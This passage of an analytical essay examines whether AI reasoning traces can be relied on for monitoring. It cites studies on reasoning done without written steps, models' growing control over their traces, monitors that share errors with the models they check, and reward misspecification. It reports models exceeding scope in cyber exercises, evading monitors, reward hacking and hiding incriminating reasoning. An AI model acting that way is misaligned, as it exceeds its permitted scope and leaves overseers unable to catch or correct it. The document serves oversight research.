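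A trace can also help to explain an action. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a limited scope. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model went outside that scope and completed a simulated attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A log of its actions alone would not show whether it had misread the task. In its traces, the model often recognised the limits before going past them, which counts against a simple misreading. However, the behaviour became much less common when the prompt stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so the original wording may have been somewhat unclear.

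Premise 1 limits the argument to difficult misconduct. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer in a safety test may not need to plan much. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also includes ordinary mistakes among the things monitors should detect, and these need no planning.

### How much a model can do without writing

Premise 2 rests on how a transformer works. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it writes the next token. For a longer calculation, an ordinary transformer has to write intermediate results and read them back. Researchers call the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps its "opaque serial depth". A model with greater opaque serial depth can do more of a hard task without showing its steps in the trace.

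UK AISI measures how well models reason without written steps by giving them mathematics problems, each rated by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

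*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate but roughly similar estimate. It places the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time without a trace between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The paper also cites a UK AISI figure of 30 minutes rather than 40, so the exact number is unsettled. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

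The time a student needs is an imperfect measure of how many steps a model takes, because a student might spend most of 40 minutes looking for an approach that the model recalls at once. But Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks where each step depends on the last, such as following a chain of look-ups, so better recall probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this ability to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicts text better, and to certain changes to the architecture. Developers can choose a different architecture, but they can hardly avoid better prediction, because pretraining is meant to improve it. OpenAI's researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, although they call their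 measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so do more reasoning without producing text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports.

Premise 2 is therefore much weaker than it was a year ago, but it may still hold for longer tasks. A model that can solve a self-contained mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, even one that would take a student 40 minutes, might still need its trace for a plan that takes many hours and has to respond to events.

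### Control over the text

Premise 3 can fail because the trace becomes hard to read, or because the model can choose what to leave out. There is some evidence of the first problem. Davies and Bearman point out that when OpenAI published reasoning from misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" beside the original text. By contrast, Google DeepMind describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon, the newest of its models in Davies and Bearman's audit, as legible and informative.

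Until recently, the evidence on the second problem was reassuring. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions with instructions such as "use no commas". On average, the models followed instructions about the answer 57.3% of the time and instructions about the trace 15.6% of the time. No model ever followed the instruction to write its trace entirely in capital letters.

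OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes a larger test, which paired over 13,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding a certain word. Current frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already a year old. Models often wrote that they had broken the instruction and then broke it again. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had used the forbidden word "XOR" and then used it four more times.

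Such failures suggest that models would find deliberate concealment difficult, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's researchers tested whether models follow a user's instructions about the trace, and a model with its own reason to hide something might do better or worse. The models may also have done poorly partly because they had little training in controlling their traces. Rewards for correct answers don't require the trace to follow instructions, and when Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on example traces that followed them, its score rose from 11% to 27%.

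OpenAI's models have since become much better at controlling their reasoning traces. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express. OpenAI also says in Astra's system card that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. Other companies report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite a slight increase in control for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over an earlier Gemini model once trace length is taken into account.

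The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, control fell by more than a factor of ten while a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on mathematics. According to the November paper, reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text from other models. The Olmo result comes from one small model trained on one kind of problem, so it is not strong evidence that further training would keep control low.

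Long traces are harder for a model to control, which still gives monitors some protection. UK AISI found that even recent models struggle to keep specified content out of a trace that runs to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网. But this protection depends on premise 2, because a model that needs fewer written steps for a task can produce a shorter trace, which is easier to control. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that models had slightly more control on easy tasks, and suggest this is because the models could have solved them without the text. In such cases, monitoring depends on the model writing more than it needs to.

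A model that can control its reasoning trace also may not use that ability against a monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and related work find that recent models evade monitors more often than earlier ones in simulated tests. However, the Russian business magazine Инк notes that in some of OpenAI's trials, greater control did not lead to greater success at evasion.

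Training could make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model for incriminating text in its reasoning, it may learn to omit the text but keep the behaviour. For this reason, OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the reasoning traces of its frontier models. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), however, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open the option of training on traces. Process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as right answers, might make models safer overall even if it makes their traces less useful to monitors.

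### Monitors that share the model's errors

A monitor has to recognise when another model's reasoning is wrong, and it may accept the same false step that the other model did. Premise 4 is easy to overlook because a capable language model can read another model's trace.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, using the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. The collision index, by contrast, compares a model with itself.

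| Leaderboard | Agreement when both models are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, where the adjustment also covered other traits such as architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a monitor from a different company than the model it checks is therefore sensible, but it won't make their errors independent.

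When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared wrong answers as right. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because the grading compared final answers, and a monitor that reads a trace may spot a false step that it would have made itself. Even so, adding monitors helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

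Shared errors probably matter less for detecting deliberate misconduct, because a monitor can recognise a stated plan to deceive someone without knowing the right answer. Guan and colleagues found that when a weak monitor can see a strong model's trace, it catches more of the model's behaviour and benefits more from extra thinking time.

But a trace can mislead a monitor too. If it contains a plausible excuse, the monitor may accept an action that would have looked suspicious by itself. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents to argue that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. They recommend testing for this directly. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* describes a similar weakness when the written reasoning is the main clue that something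 is wrong. Developers therefore need to compare the same monitor's results with and without the trace.

### Hidden intentions and unnoticed mistakes

A model that plans to do something and might hide it has to represent the plan somewhere, and if the plan is complicated enough, the trace is a likely place. But a model that makes a mistake without detecting it has no plan to hide, so even a faithful trace of its reasoning would look harmless.

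In the workplace chat with the impossible statistics, for example, the faulty judgement came before the trace, so a monitor looking for deception would have had none to find.

A clean trace is therefore much more reassuring in one case than in the other. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs have a certain fault, and that a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the monitor catches 90% of the faulty outputs, the chance that an unflagged output is faulty falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If it catches only 18%, the chance falls only to about 8.8%, so a clean trace provides almost no reassurance.

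In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions in the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but they rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked the model to score two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the prompt asked for correct code, but they rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

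By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, against 5% for copies trained with a correct reward. Their traces changed much less than their outputs, and they continued to reason about the request. On the first task, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as many words. A monitor that saw the task and the trace flagged 18% of the bad outputs. The reward depended only on the output, so the models had not been trained to hide anything.

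It is hard to say whether such a model "notices" what it is doing, but its trace is unhelpful either way. The test also withheld the output from the monitor. Although the traces failed as evidence, simpler checks would have worked. A program that counts words would have caught every violation of the word limit, and comparing many scores would have revealed the preference for Gemini.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model compare outputs with high and low rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour, then added that description to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and some traces then contained explicit references to the need to write faulty code. Part of this gain may come from models repeating what was in the prompt. The method might not expose a learned habit that the description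 missed.

### A diagnosis influenced by the patient's sex

In a different experiment, Bürger and colleagues ruled out the possibility that these models didn't need their traces, which would have made premise 2 false. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of patients, with 22 attributes such as age, sex and laboratory results, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions.

To check that the reasoning trace was necessary, the study counted only patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when made to answer at once. The trace therefore could not be a justification for a diagnosis the model had already reached.

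Then they removed one attribute, such as the sentence stating the patient's sex, and sampled new traces. Let *p* be the share of runs with the correct diagnosis when the attribute is present, and *q* the share when it is absent. The minimum share of correct responses that the attribute must have influenced is

*R* = (*p* − *q*) / *p*

If the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex and 40% without it, *R* is 0.2, meaning that at least a fifth of the correct responses depended on that information. The monitorability score is the share of traces that show the attribute's influence divided by *R*, capped at 1. If 2% of the traces show it, the score is 0.1. Repeating the patient's sex at the start of a trace doesn't count as showing its influence, because models often list every attribute before they begin.

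In the real results, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid medicine) influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the traces gave either one as a reason for the diagnosis, and both scores were close to zero. Age and sex also had low scores on a second medical test with 48 possible conditions.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex could influence the model's choice of answer without changing the trace. They took traces written without the patient's sex, found the point at which the answer settled, and added the missing sentence to the prompt while keeping the trace and its internal state fixed. The effect on the answer was only about 7% of the original effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come from changing how the model wrote the trace.

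This is a serious problem for the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. The computation passed through the text, as the premise requires, but as a slight bias spread across many steps that were about other things. A reader could follow every sentence without learning that the patient's sex had mattered.

The influence may have been justified. Thyroid disease is more common in women, so a doctor might reasonably consider the patient's sex. The score also covers only correct diagnoses. But an unjustified influence could enter the same way and leave an equally clean reasoning trace. The experiment can't show which individual responses the attribute changed. It tested four models, the largest of which had 31 billion parameters.

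Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more reliable when the monitored behaviour itself needs many consecutive steps, as a complicated plan does. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both the failures they report and the earlier successes. It would also explain why the same model's traces can be good evidence about scheming but poor evidence about bias.

### What else a monitor could use

Reasoning traces are still worth monitoring despite their weaknesses. UK AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, although it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. 凤凰网 reports that when Astra agents misbehaved inside OpenAI, their reasoning remained transparent. An incriminating trace is much stronger evidence than a clean one, because a model is unlikely to write down a harmful plan that it doesn't have.

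Developers can also use a smaller model and let it think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and that it is easier to monitor. However, it costs more to run, which a company serving millions of requests may not accept. The researchers also improved monitorability by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor its reasoning about them. Those questions might help reveal a mistake the model hadn't noticed, if one of them prompts it to check the right thing.

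Replacing traces altogether would be harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. UK AISI adds in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, which could help detect a plan that the model represents internally but doesn't write down. They may be less useful for catching a mistake the model hasn't noticed, since the model may not represent the mistake at all. In the workplace chat, for example, probes couldn't distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones.

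Testing the output or changing the input is usually a better way to find unnoticed mistakes than reading the reasoning. A program can recalculate a confidence interval, and a developer can remove a patient's sex and see whether the diagnosis changes. The second method works only if someone suspects the right attribute. It also takes a lot of computing. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on high-end chips to study four fairly small models.

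The number of warnings a monitor raises can be misleading as models become harder to monitor. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The difference may well reflect better behaviour, but if the flags depended partly on reasoning traces, some of it could come from traces that reveal less. Tests with known misconduct are needed to distinguish better behaviour from less revealing traces.

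### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five kinds of evidence, one for each condition that trace monitoring depends on.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| The trace exists and the model needs it | Access to raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
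| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The trace adds something to the actions | The monitor's results with actions only, the trace only, and both |

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully report the last item and partly report the other four. Companies usually received a partial mark because they covered only one domain or method, published the result outside the system card, or gave a summary instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman argue that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each item, but this is limited support because no company has fully reported the other four. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

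Other proposals focus on premise 2. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover released models and internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders might not need to see the architecture, because employee interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Including prototypes matters because a company could otherwise commit to a less monitorable design long before anyone outside knew of it.

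A company can report a decline in a model's monitorability and still release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. They summarise a proposal by Shah and Dragan that would go further than disclosure and require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor.

Most of these measures concern models that might misbehave. Faithfulness tests come closest to covering unnoticed mistakes, because some of them check whether a trace mentions something shown to have changed the answer. But Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the results harder to game. A company could therefore report all five items using obvious hints and never test for an influence as subtle as the patient's sex.
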